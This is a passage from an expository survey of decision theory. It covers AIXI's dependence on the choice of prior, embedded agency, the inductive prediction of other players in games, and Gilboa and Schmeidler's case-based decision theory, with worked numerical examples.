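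Planning of this kind takes the value of information into account. Suppose an old lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull, and a new lever has a 1/3 chance of always giving 1 and a 2/3 chance of always giving nothing. With one pull left, the old lever is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.33. With ten pulls left, the agent can try the new lever and go back if it gives nothing. The expected total is then 1/3 · 10 + 2/3 · 4.5, or about 6.3, against 5 for never trying it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as settling the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward implicitly, without a separate rule for exploration.

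### How a bad prior prevents learning

The unfavourable possibility could instead be that pulling the new lever pays nothing and disables the old one for good. With n pulls left, trying the new lever is then worth n/3 and leaving it alone is worth n/2, so the agent will never try it, however long it has to live. Pulling the old lever will never change its beliefs about the new one, because the old lever pays 0.5 under both hypotheses.

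Leike and Hutter prove that a choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy. For a given policy π, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure, an outcome they call "hell". The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so this counts as a universal prior.

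As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions and their relative weights never change, so the punishing environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε). On a scale where the highest possible future reward is 1, departing from π is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXI will follow π as long as it expects π to yield more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it could forgo almost 99 per cent of the possible reward rather than depart from π. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

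These priors look contrived, and the theorem does not show that an ordinary programming language would produce one. But requiring short translators between machines would not clearly exclude all of them. For ε = 0.01, a 7-bit translator is enough to run the original machine's programs on the bad one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the original machine, π and ε, so it can also be fairly short if π is simple, such as "do nothing".

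Other choices of machine or prior cause different failures. For an AIXI with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which its actions make no difference to the rewards it expects, so every policy is equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant with limits on running time and program length, from acting at all.

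### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different acts after some history. Another environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever after the given policy's act and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

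A second claim to optimality rests on a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which averages a policy's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but only if the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. If it uses another machine, AIXI's score can be close to the minimum, and for a suitable machine a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

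AIXI still has a weaker guarantee. It learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, though it may never learn what reward it would have received by acting otherwise. An agent of this kind does come to act optimally in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, if its horizon is long enough. For the general case, Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp, which explores more than expected utility recommends. Its average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero whatever the reference machine. But BayesExp has two drawbacks where some mistakes are irreversible. It must sometimes take exploratory acts that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward, and it can satisfy the guarantee by falling into a trap, since all policies do equally well once there is no way out.

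### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but can't be harmed by anything in the game. A real agent runs on hardware that events in the world can damage or alter. AIXI cannot simply add itself to its model, because its decisions have a higher level of incomputability than any of its hypotheses.

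The most direct repair is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole record of acts and observations, as if a single program generated both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Others had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examine it in an environment that copies the agent's acts, returning 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. They prove that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole series of results falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because its prior gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight.

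The proof relies on an imaginary adversary that chooses an incomputable sequence of acts. Joint AIXI chooses its own acts and may never produce such a sequence, so its performance in reasonable environments is still unknown. Because some programs stop producing output, Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them at every step to add up to 1 is a partial remedy, since joint AIXI then learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever the acts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments, but the question is open.

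Another repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. If a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle may answer at random. With it, an agent like AIXI can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that a program can approximate such an oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how such an agent would approach improving itself.

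*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to define an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its prior covers whole universes, including the agent, and favours those with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent starts out inclined to think that other agents resemble it.

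Suppose two identical agents must each cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, so it cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, which rates an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, and it recommends defecting because neither agent can influence the other. This dispute does not arise in Savage's table of acts and states, which assumes that the agent's choice has no bearing on which state holds. An agent that models itself as part of the world cannot take that for granted, so it needs a rule of choice as well as a prior.

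## Predicting other players by induction

In many decisions, the outcome of an act depends on what other people choose. The forum post that introduced the name "inductive decision theory" applies Solomonoff's prior to this problem. The theory is descriptive, meaning it predicts what people will do, not what they ought to do. An agent uses these predictions to find its own best act. The author calls the proposal "just a general idea" and may develop it if time allows.

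### The forum proposal

The author starts by observing that people don't always maximise expected utility, that they learn about each other's strategies from experience, and that what one person did in a situation is some guide to what another will do in a similar one. The author knows of no framework in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on each other, that takes all three observations into account.

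The proposed prior assumes that a single program generates the acts of all the players, so evidence about one player is also evidence about the others. The program may still treat players differently, with a clause such as "if the player is Ann, do this". The prior gives more weight to shorter programs. It also gives extra weight to acts that are optimal for the player who takes them, assuming that this player predicts everyone else by the same theory.

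The author argues that if Solomonoff's method is the right way to predict reality, it is also the right way to predict people, since they are part of reality. This argument is weak for short games. Solomonoff's bound limits total squared error to about 0.35 for each bit of the true program's length. The error over ten rounds cannot exceed 10 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing if the program behind people's behaviour is longer than 28 bits, as it surely is.

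### A worked example

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is therefore the better act only if the probability that the other hunter also chooses stag is above 3/4.

Suppose Cara will hunt with Ann several times and then with Ben. The post contains no formulas, so this example uses four invented programs and assumes that people deviate from their program one time in ten. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The copying program gets four times the weight its length alone would give it, because copying is the best reply to a partner who repeats their last act.

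| Program for every player | Length | Starting probability | Probability after Ann hunts stag three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hunt stag | 4 bits | 0.32 | 0.878 |
| Always hunt hare | 4 bits | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| Hunt stag first, then copy the partner's last act | 6 bits | 0.32 | 0.011 |
| Ann hunts stag, everyone else hunts hare | 7 bits | 0.04 | 0.110 |

Cara considers only the current round. At first, programs with a total probability of 0.68 predict that Ann will hunt stag. Allowing for errors, the chance that she does is 0.9 · 0.68 + 0.1 · 0.32 = 0.644. This makes hunting stag worth about 2.6 to Cara, so she hunts hare, while Ann hunts stag. The copying program now predicts that Ann will switch to hare, and Cara hunts hare again. Ann stays with stag, which counts heavily against the copying program. In the third round, hunting stag is worth about 3.3 to Cara, so she hunts stag too.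 After Ann hunts stag for the third time, the chance that she will do so again is 0.90.

Cara then meets Ben for the first time. Without the experience of Ann, Cara would have given Ben a 0.61 chance of hunting stag and would have hunted hare. Cara now gives Ben a 0.81 chance, and so hunts stag. A theory with a separate program for each player would have left the chance at 0.61.

How much Ann's behaviour affects the prediction of Ben's depends on the programming language, which is the reference machine problem again. If the language had a short expression for "Ann", so that the fourth program took only 4 bits, Ben's chance of hunting stag would be 0.50 and Cara would hunt hare.

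### Three obstacles and three cut-offs

The author gives three reasons why nobody can compute the optimal acts exactly, and proposes a cut-off for each:

- There are infinitely many programs, so the agent considers only some of the most probable ones.
- Some programs run forever, so the agent assumes that any program exceeding a set number of operations returns a random act.
- Ann's best act may depend on Ben's, which depends on Ann's, and so on without end. At a certain depth, the agent assumes that the player acts at random.

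With these cut-offs the method is computable, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it. An opponent who can run the same calculation can always do the opposite of what the method predicts. A sequence that defeats the method looks contrived when it comes from nature, but an opponent in a competitive game has a good reason to produce it.

The third cut-off can settle the whole decision. In the Stag Hunt, a partner who acts at random hunts stag half the time, so hunting stag is worth 2 on average and the best reply is hare. Hare is also the best reply to a player who reasons this way, and so on at every greater depth. If a shared stag were worth 7 instead of 4, the same procedure would recommend stag at every depth. Yet in both versions, the best reply is to hunt whatever the partner hunts. The assumption of a random player determines which of these outcomes the procedure recommends, although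 nobody believes that people act at random.

In Stag Hunt experiments, the post notes, people who can talk to each other agree on stag and keep to the agreement. The post therefore suggests improving the agent by giving a high prior probability to the rule that people honour agreements that benefit them and are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. This seems sensible, but the support for the rule comes from knowledge of people, not from program length.

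### Earlier models of play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is one of several older models that do part of what the author wants. A player assumes that each opponent chooses acts with fixed but unknown probabilities, estimates those probabilities from the opponent's past acts, and plays the best reply. With suitable starting counts, this is Carnap's formula applied to an opponent's acts. If λ = 2, Cara gives Ann a 4/5 chance of hunting stag after seeing her do so three times in a row. A player using this method learns from experience but cannot detect that an opponent is alternating between acts. In the usual form of the method, Cara also cannot use Ann's record to predict Ben, although a player who meets many strangers can pool their records.

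Level-k reasoning, which economists developed in the 1990s, describes how people play a game for the first time. A level-0 player acts at random or by some simple habit, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Suppose everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so level 1 picks 33 and level 2 picks 22, while unlimited reasoning leads to 0. Most first-time players choose as if they stopped after one or two steps. The forum proposal's depth limit turns its strategic players into level-k reasoners, with the depth as k.

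Quantal response models assume that people make mistakes, but that larger mistakes are less likely than smaller ones. In a common version, the probability of an act is proportional to e^(β · EU), where EU is the act's expected utility and β measures the player's precision. If hunting stag has an expected utility of 3.6 and hunting hare has 3, a player with β = 1 hunts stag 65 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, players have correct beliefs about the probabilities of each other's choices, so the basic model doesn't explain how they learned those probabilities.

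Experience-weighted attraction, which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho published in 1999, combines learning with error. Each act has a score, and players are more likely to choose acts with higher scores. After each round, the chosen act's score gains the payoff received, and every other act's score gains a fraction δ of what that act would have earned. Older experience gradually counts for less. When Cara hunts hare and Ann hunts stag, Cara's score for hare gains 3 and her score for stag gains 4δ. At δ = 0, Cara learns only from the rewards she receives. At δ = 1, with suitable settings for how experience fades, her scores follow the expected payoffs of fictitious play.

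| Model | Learning during play | Error | Resemblance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Yes | Only in variants with random choice | Only if the player pools records |
| Level-k reasoning | No | Yes, through limited reasoning | Yes, through a shared distribution of levels |
| Quantal response | No | Yes | Yes, through shared precision |
| Experience-weighted attraction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the analyst fits it to other people |

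The author's claim that no framework covers all three observations is therefore too strong. A researcher can fit experience-weighted attraction to one group of people and use it to predict another. The forum proposal also lets the agent learn during the game how much people resemble each other, and the resemblance can take any form that a program can express.

### A test with short programs

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a working predictor along similar lines, called ROTE. It shows a language model a record of someone's behaviour and asks for many concise Python programs that might explain it. It then weights these programs by Bayes' rule. Each program gives its predicted act a probability of 1 − ε and divides the small remainder, ε, among the other acts. This ε is much like the error rate in Cara's example.

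In one test, ten people acted out ten routines in a simple grid world with walls and coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched the first twenty steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted about as accurately as these observers, and more accurately than a neural network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model asked directly for the next action, and a method that infers a person's beliefs and goals. ROTE beat the human observers on some repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, but the observers were much better at predicting someone patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

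The test somewhat favours programs because the participants followed set routines. They also acted alone, so nobody had to predict a person who was predicting them. The results support short programs with an error term as a practical way to predict behaviour. They do not test the extra weight that the forum proposal gives to optimal acts, or its use of a single program for everyone, since ROTE infers separate programs for each individual.

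### The regress of mutual prediction

A depth limit cuts the regress off at an arbitrary point. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players who learn can sometimes avoid the regress altogether. Meulemans and colleagues restate their theorem for a game that repeats forever, in which all players see every past act and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, where a strategy is a rule for acting after every possible history. The players condition on what they see and always choose the plan with the highest expected utility.

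The theorem requires a "grain of truth", which means that each player's prior gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The players' predictions of future play then converge to the truth, however small this probability is. Since each player plays a best reply to nearly correct predictions, play eventually comes as close as one likes to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, so in the Stag Hunt they may learn to predict perfectly that everyone will hunt hare forever.

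The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. Two people using fictitious play each assume that the other chooses acts at random with fixed probabilities, but both are adapting, so each gives the other's true strategy a probability of zero. Suppose Ann adds Ben's adaptive strategy to the list of strategies she considers possible. Her best reply may then change to a strategy missing from Ben's list. If Ben adds it, his best reply may change too, and Ann's list is incomplete again. They need a list that already contains the best replies calculated from it.

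Ordinary AIXI agents fail this condition because they cannot appear among their own hypotheses. The reflective oracles of the previous section avoid this problem. A program can query such an oracle about whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than p. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 1 if the answer is no and 0 if it is yes. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the contradiction disappears. Earlier researchers proved that such oracles exist as mathematical objects, and that agents that use them can have a grain of truth about each other.

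### Embedded universal predictive intelligence

Kalai and Lehrer's players treat their own choices as independent of everyone else's. The forum proposal's single program undermines this assumption, because if it generates both Cara's acts and Ann's, Cara's choice is evidence about Ann's. The post doesn't explore the consequences, but Meulemans and colleagues build their theory around them.

The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe has a prior over whole universes that include the agent itself, and it treats its own acts as evidence about the other players. They prove that Solomonoff's prior always links an agent's policy to its environment in this way, for any reference machine. The forum author assumes that people resemble each other, whereas here some resemblance follows from the prior's preference for short descriptions.

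Meulemans and colleagues also define a new kind of equilibrium for such agents, the subjective embedded equilibrium. In it, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including what it can infer about others from its own acts, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that play in a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if each agent's prior has a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself, and never completely rules out any act or history.

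The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the result. The players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In this example, the players are identical but don't know it, and they care only about the current round, so they don't fear retaliation. Each gives a prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool.

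Against a copy, cooperating earns 2 instead of 1. Against an independent opponent, it earns 1 less than defecting, whatever the opponent does. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. The evidence comes from mutual defection. If the players are copies, k rounds of it require only one policy that defects k times, but if they are independent, they require two. After k such rounds, the probability of a copy is

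α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k),

where m_k is the prior probability that a policy from the pool defects for k rounds against a defector.

As an invented example, suppose that α is 0.1, that 5 per cent of the pool defects forever, and that half of the remaining defectors stop in each round. The probability that the other agent is a copy rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and then 0.504 after four rounds, so both agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. If 20 per cent of the pool defects forever, the probability never exceeds 0.36 and the agents always defect. Both patterns lead to subjective embedded equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because describing two copies takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to expect copies only if the world favours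 short descriptions, an assumption that Solomonoff's theorem does not support either.

An ordinary agent could behave the same way if it assigned probability α to an environment that copies its actions. It would then cooperate because it mistakenly believed that its choice caused the other player's. But such an odd environment is harder to justify on grounds of simplicity.

Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to agents that model themselves, so that the grain of truth is guaranteed for a wide range of universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about its own predictions. The inductor ignores programs that never produce an answer, whereas a reflective oracle may assign their missing probability arbitrarily. However, agents that use the inductor must all share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

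The theory has serious limits as a guide for real agents. Its universal agents are incomputable, and they must all consult the same oracle, which in effect fixes in advance what they predict about each other. Practical approximations will probably lack the grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the benefit would remain. When agents must also learn their rewards from experience, equilibrium alone implies almost nothing about what they will do, because any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium. This is possible because each agent may have a prior like those that keep AIXI following a bad policy.

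### Cooperation between trained agents

Much of the same team later studied agents that a computer can run. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against a simple opponent, which had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. The networks' input did not identify the kind of opponent, so they had to infer it from the play.

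Networks trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told them who the opponent was, or trained them only against another learner, the networks ended up defecting. Training against the simple opponents teaches a network to adapt within a game, which lets another player extort it by steering it into cooperating while keeping the larger share. When two extorting networks met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

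The experiment supports the idea that agents can learn to predict varied opponents from a short record, and that this can change how they play. It does not directly support reasoning about copies, because Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to each network's influence on the other's later actions. The agents in the theoretical example, by contrast, cooperate even though they ignore all later rounds.

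## Case-based decision theory

The theories in the last three sections all start with a prior, and a different prior can reverse their decisions. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) instead have the agent rate each act by its results in similar past problems, which requires neither a prior nor a list of states.

The theory is meant for problems whose states are hard to list. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* gives the example of a couple hiring a nanny. A candidate might be negligent, dishonest, untidy or likely to leave at short notice, and each state would have to specify which of these faults every candidate has. With five candidates and four possible faults, there are already more than a million states. The couple are more likely to ask for references on how each candidate performed in other homes, and to trust most the families that resemble their own. Gilboa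 and Schmeidler take this principle from Hume, who wrote that "from causes which appear similar we expect similar effects".

### Adding up similar cases

A case consists of a past problem, the act someone chose in it and the result. The agent's memory is the set of cases it knows about, including other people's. A similarity function s gives each past problem q a number from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the present problem p, and a utility function u rates each result r. The rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) published gives an act a the value

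U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r), summed over all remembered cases in which someone chose a.

The agent chooses the act with the highest value. Suppose a doctor is deciding between treatments A and B and remembers three earlier patients.

| Patient | Treatment | Utility of result | Similarity to present patient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Second | A | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
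| Third | B | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Treatment A scores 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 and treatment B scores 1.6, so the doctor chooses A.

A second version of the rule divides each act's sum by the total similarity of its cases, giving a weighted average. Treatment A then scores 1.9/1.3, or about 1.46, and treatment B scores 1.6/0.4, or 4, so the doctor chooses B.

Each version has a weakness. The sum favours acts that people have chosen often, so a long series of mediocre results can outweigh a few excellent ones. The average ignores how much evidence there is. Treatment B would still score 4 if its only patient had a similarity of 0.001 to the present one, but would drop to 0 if the similarity were exactly zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler find the average more plausible when nearly the same problem recurs, and the sum more plausible when memory contains only remotely similar problems. They treat the sum as the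 main rule.

In case-based decision theory, the similarity a person assigns to a past case depends on whether they recall it as well as how similar they judge it to be. For example, a voter considering military intervention in Bosnia might agree, if asked, that the Korean War was similar, but never think of it unprompted. In the theory, the Korean War then has a similarity of zero for that voter. This makes more sense as a description of how people choose than as advice on how they should, since forgetting a relevant case doesn't justify ignoring it.

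The basic rule also treats every act as unrelated to every other. Someone looking for a flat has never rented the one on offer, but may have rented another on the same street and disliked the noise. A more general version therefore compares problem-act pairs, so that experience with one act affects the score of another. The most general version compares whole cases, including their results. A person who has used drinks machines can then expect a sandwich machine to deliver a sandwich, although no remembered case ended with one.

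### Zero as an aspiration level

Under the basic rule, an act that nobody has tried scores zero, because there are no cases to add up. The agent therefore prefers any act with a positive score to an untried act, and prefers an untried act to any act with a negative score. Zero is the agent's aspiration level, the result it counts as neither good nor bad.

Suppose each act always leads to the same result, but the agent doesn't know this. It begins with an arbitrary act. If the result is below the aspiration level, the act's score becomes negative and the agent tries something else on the next similar problem. Once an act gives a result above the aspiration level, the agent repeats it forever, even if a much better act remains untried. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. If every act disappoints, the agent chooses the one whose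 score is least negative.

Unlike in expected utility theory, adding the same number to every utility can change a decision here, because it moves the results relative to zero. Replacing u(r) in the rule with u(r) − H makes the aspiration level H explicit. In the doctor's example, A then scores 1.9 − 1.3H and B scores 1.6 − 0.4H.

| Aspiration level | Treatment A | Treatment B | Untried treatment | Choice |
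|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | B |
| 5 | −4.6 | −0.4 | 0 | Untried |

The choice switches from A to B at an aspiration level of 1/3. The aspiration level thus functions partly as a prior, since it determines how promising unknown options look.

The basic rule is crude because it gives every untried act a score of zero, whether the act is harmless or deadly. A dissatisfied doctor following it would be as willing to try a poison as a new drug. The general version helps because it also considers similarities between acts, so the doctor can judge a poison by the results of similar poisons. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow hypothetical cases in memory. In their example, a driver who takes road A to the airport learns on the way that road B is closed. The driver can then add to memory an imaginary case in which taking road B led to a long delay. But an agent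 that relies on many such cases is again reasoning about hypothetical outcomes, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The axioms

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their formula from preferences between acts. They assume that the agent can rank the acts given its actual memory, and also given any imaginary memory in which the same cases occur more or fewer times. The order of the cases makes no difference. Four axioms then restrict the rankings:

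- **Ranking.** Given any memory, the agent can compare any two acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle.
- **Combination.** If two separate memories each favour act a over act b, the two memories together also favour a.
- **Comparability.** If one memory favours a over b, enough repetitions of it will outweigh any other memory.
- **Diversity.** For any four acts and any order of preference among them, some memory would lead the agent to rank them in that order.

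If there are at least four acts, these axioms imply that each case gives each act a fixed amount of support, and that the agent prefers the act with the greatest total support. To derive the basic rule, one must also assume that the comparison of two acts depends only on cases in which someone chose one of them.

The theory must then split the support from a case into similarity and utility, which these axioms alone can't do. A person may repeat an act because they liked the result and consider the two problems similar, or because they disliked the result and consider the problems opposites. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker's *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory* (2002) derives the similarity and utility functions together from a richer set of preferences.

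Combination is the most important of the axioms. Suppose two doctors at different hospitals, with no patients in common, both recommend treatment a over treatment b. If combination holds, they would still recommend a after pooling their records, so the patient does not need to ask them to do so. An example with two coins shows that the averaged rule violates combination, even though the axiom sounds reasonable.

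| Tosses | Coin a: heads | Coin b: heads | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 110 of 1,000 (11%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | a |
| Second set | 90 of 100 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | a |
| Both sets | 200 of 1,100 (18%) | 810 of 1,100 (74%) | b |

Gilboa and Schmeidler answer that such results would be very unlikely if all the tosses took place under the same conditions. Perhaps the machine that tossed the coins in the second set is biased towards heads. An agent that notices this will no longer treat the two sets as equally similar to the next toss, and the conflict disappears. This is a good answer, but it saves the axiom by requiring a better similarity function.

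The comparability axiom rules out a surgeon who acts only on the most similar past patient, however many slightly less similar patients had the opposite result. Gilboa and Schmeidler count this against the surgeon's method. They are less confident about the diversity axiom, which they admit is too restrictive for many purposes. For example, an investor violates it by always ranking selling 200 shares between selling 100 and selling 300, whatever the evidence.

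### When satisficing leads to the best act

An agent with a fixed aspiration level can keep choosing a poor act forever. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Case-Based Optimization* (1996) shows how adjusting the aspiration level can prevent this. In their model, the agent faces the same problem repeatedly and chooses from a finite number of acts. The utility of each act varies randomly around a fixed mean, independently of what happened before.

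The adjustment has to be both "realistic" and "ambitious". It is realistic if the aspiration level normally moves towards the best average result of any act so far. It is ambitious if the agent either starts with a very high aspiration level or occasionally raises it to a fixed amount above the best average so far.

Suppose someone chooses between two cafés every day. A visit to café X is always worth 1 and a visit to café Y is always worth 4. The aspiration level starts at 0 and normally moves halfway to the best average so far. On day 5 the person sets it 1 above that average instead.

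| Day | Aspiration level | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | X, arbitrarily |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | X |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | X |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0 | X |
| 5 | 2 | −4 | 0 | Y |
| 6 | 3 | −8 | 1 | Y |

Without the rise on day 5, the aspiration level would approach 1 from below and the person would visit X forever. After day 5, the level moves towards 4. Later rises will sometimes lead the person to return to X for a day, but this happens less often as the rises become rarer.

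Gilboa and Schmeidler prove two theorems about random results. In the first, if the agent starts with a high enough aspiration level and adjusts it realistically, then, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the share of rounds in which it chooses an act with the highest expected utility approaches 1. The starting level required depends on the acts' true distributions, which the agent doesn't know. In the second, the agent also never stops occasionally raising its aspiration level, but does so in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. The same result then holds with probability 1 from any starting level. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that continuing to raise the aspiration level matters more than starting with a high one.

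An ambitious but unrealistic aspiration level also fails. If the café visitor's aspiration level stayed at 100, each visit to X would lower X's score by 99 and each visit to Y would lower Y's by 96. The visitor would keep switching between them and choose Y only about 51 per cent of the time.

The theorems require the agent to choose acts by the sum but adjust its aspirations by the average, and neither rule on its own seems to guarantee the result. An agent that uses the average alone may never return to a good act that happened to turn out badly the first few times. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the mixture by comparing the agent to a person who eats at a different restaurant each night for variety but would still recommend the best one to a visitor. The theorems also require a finite number of acts, since otherwise an agent with high aspirations could go on trying new ones indefinitely.

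The result also depends on the similarity between acts. In *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, Guerdjikova (2008) applies the same adjustment to acts that resemble each other, such as neighbouring prices, and shows that the agent generally does not learn to choose the best act. With a concave similarity function, the agent ends up choosing only acts at the ends of the range.

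Unlike AIXI with an unfavourable prior, this agent will eventually try every act. That is an advantage only because the model excludes acts that do permanent damage. The theorems apply to problems that recur in the same form, so they give little support to using the rule on problems that do not, which are the ones Gilboa and Schmeidler designed the theory for.

### Relation to expected utility

Expected utility theory and case-based decision theory both rank acts by weighted sums of utilities. Expected utility theory evaluates every act in every state, with probabilities that add up to 1. The case-based rule evaluates each act on its own set of cases, with similarities that need not add up to a fixed total. An expected utility maximiser starts with all the possibilities and learns by ruling some out, while a case-based agent starts with an empty memory and learns by adding cases to it.

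Gilboa and Schmeidler regard case-based decision theory and expected utility theory as complements. They add a third category, structural ignorance, to Knight's risk and uncertainty. It covers problems that do not come with a list of states and for which the agent cannot easily construct one. They recommend expected utility for risk, its generalisations for uncertainty when no prior is available, and case-based reasoning for structural ignorance. They also sort decisions by familiarity. Drivers stop at red lights by rule, people can analyse a familiar decision such as buying insurance in terms of states, and someone considering marriage or an investment in an unstable country has to draw on loosely related cases.

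An agent can always construct the states by treating each possible assignment of outcomes to acts as a state, so three acts and three outcomes give 27 states. Savage's theorem then requires preferences over all of the roughly 7.6 trillion functions from those states to the outcomes, though the agent can choose only three of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's own axioms also require imaginary comparisons, since the agent must rank acts given memories it doesn't have. They reply that only an outside observer needs these rankings, to work out the agent's similarity function. An agent that knows its own judgments can apply the rule without them.

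The theories are also easy to translate into each other. In the boat example from the first section, the agent could remember four imaginary cases, one for each combination of act and state, and give each a similarity of 0.5. Each act's score then equals its expected utility. If the agent learns that the boat is seaworthy, the similarity of the two cases with an unseaworthy boat drops to zero. Conversely, if someone never tries certain acts, they could be satisficing, but they could also be maximising expected utility with a prior that makes those acts look bad. Akihiko Matsui's *Expected utility and case-based reasoning* (2000) proves a formal equivalence between the two theories that does not rely on imaginary cases.

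An observer therefore cannot tell from choices alone which theory is correct without first fixing what counts as a state or a case. Experimenters who test the case-based rule do this by controlling what their subjects have seen. The equivalence matters less to an agent who wants advice, because the agent needs different information to apply each theory. A president deciding whether to intervene in Bosnia can say which past wars seem relevant, but would struggle to assign probabilities to every way a war might develop.

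### Combining cases, rules and probabilities

A person may use both kinds of reasoning on the same problem. *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2011) models prediction with both, along with reasoning from general rules. In its example, an analyst predicts each year whether the price of oil will rise, given changes in demand and in the level of conflict in the Middle East.

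Each hypothesis in the model is a set of possible complete histories of the world. The three kinds of reasoning use different kinds of hypotheses:

- A Bayesian hypothesis is a single complete history, which specifies demand, conflict and the price in every year.
- A case-based hypothesis links two years. It might state that if demand and conflict both rise in year 3 and again in year 10, the price will move in the same direction in both years.
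- A rule-based hypothesis covers many years, such as "whenever conflict increases, the price rises".

The agent gives each hypothesis a weight and discards those that the evidence contradicts. To make a prediction, it adds up the weights of the remaining hypotheses that support each outcome. If only single histories have weight, this is the same as conditioning a prior.

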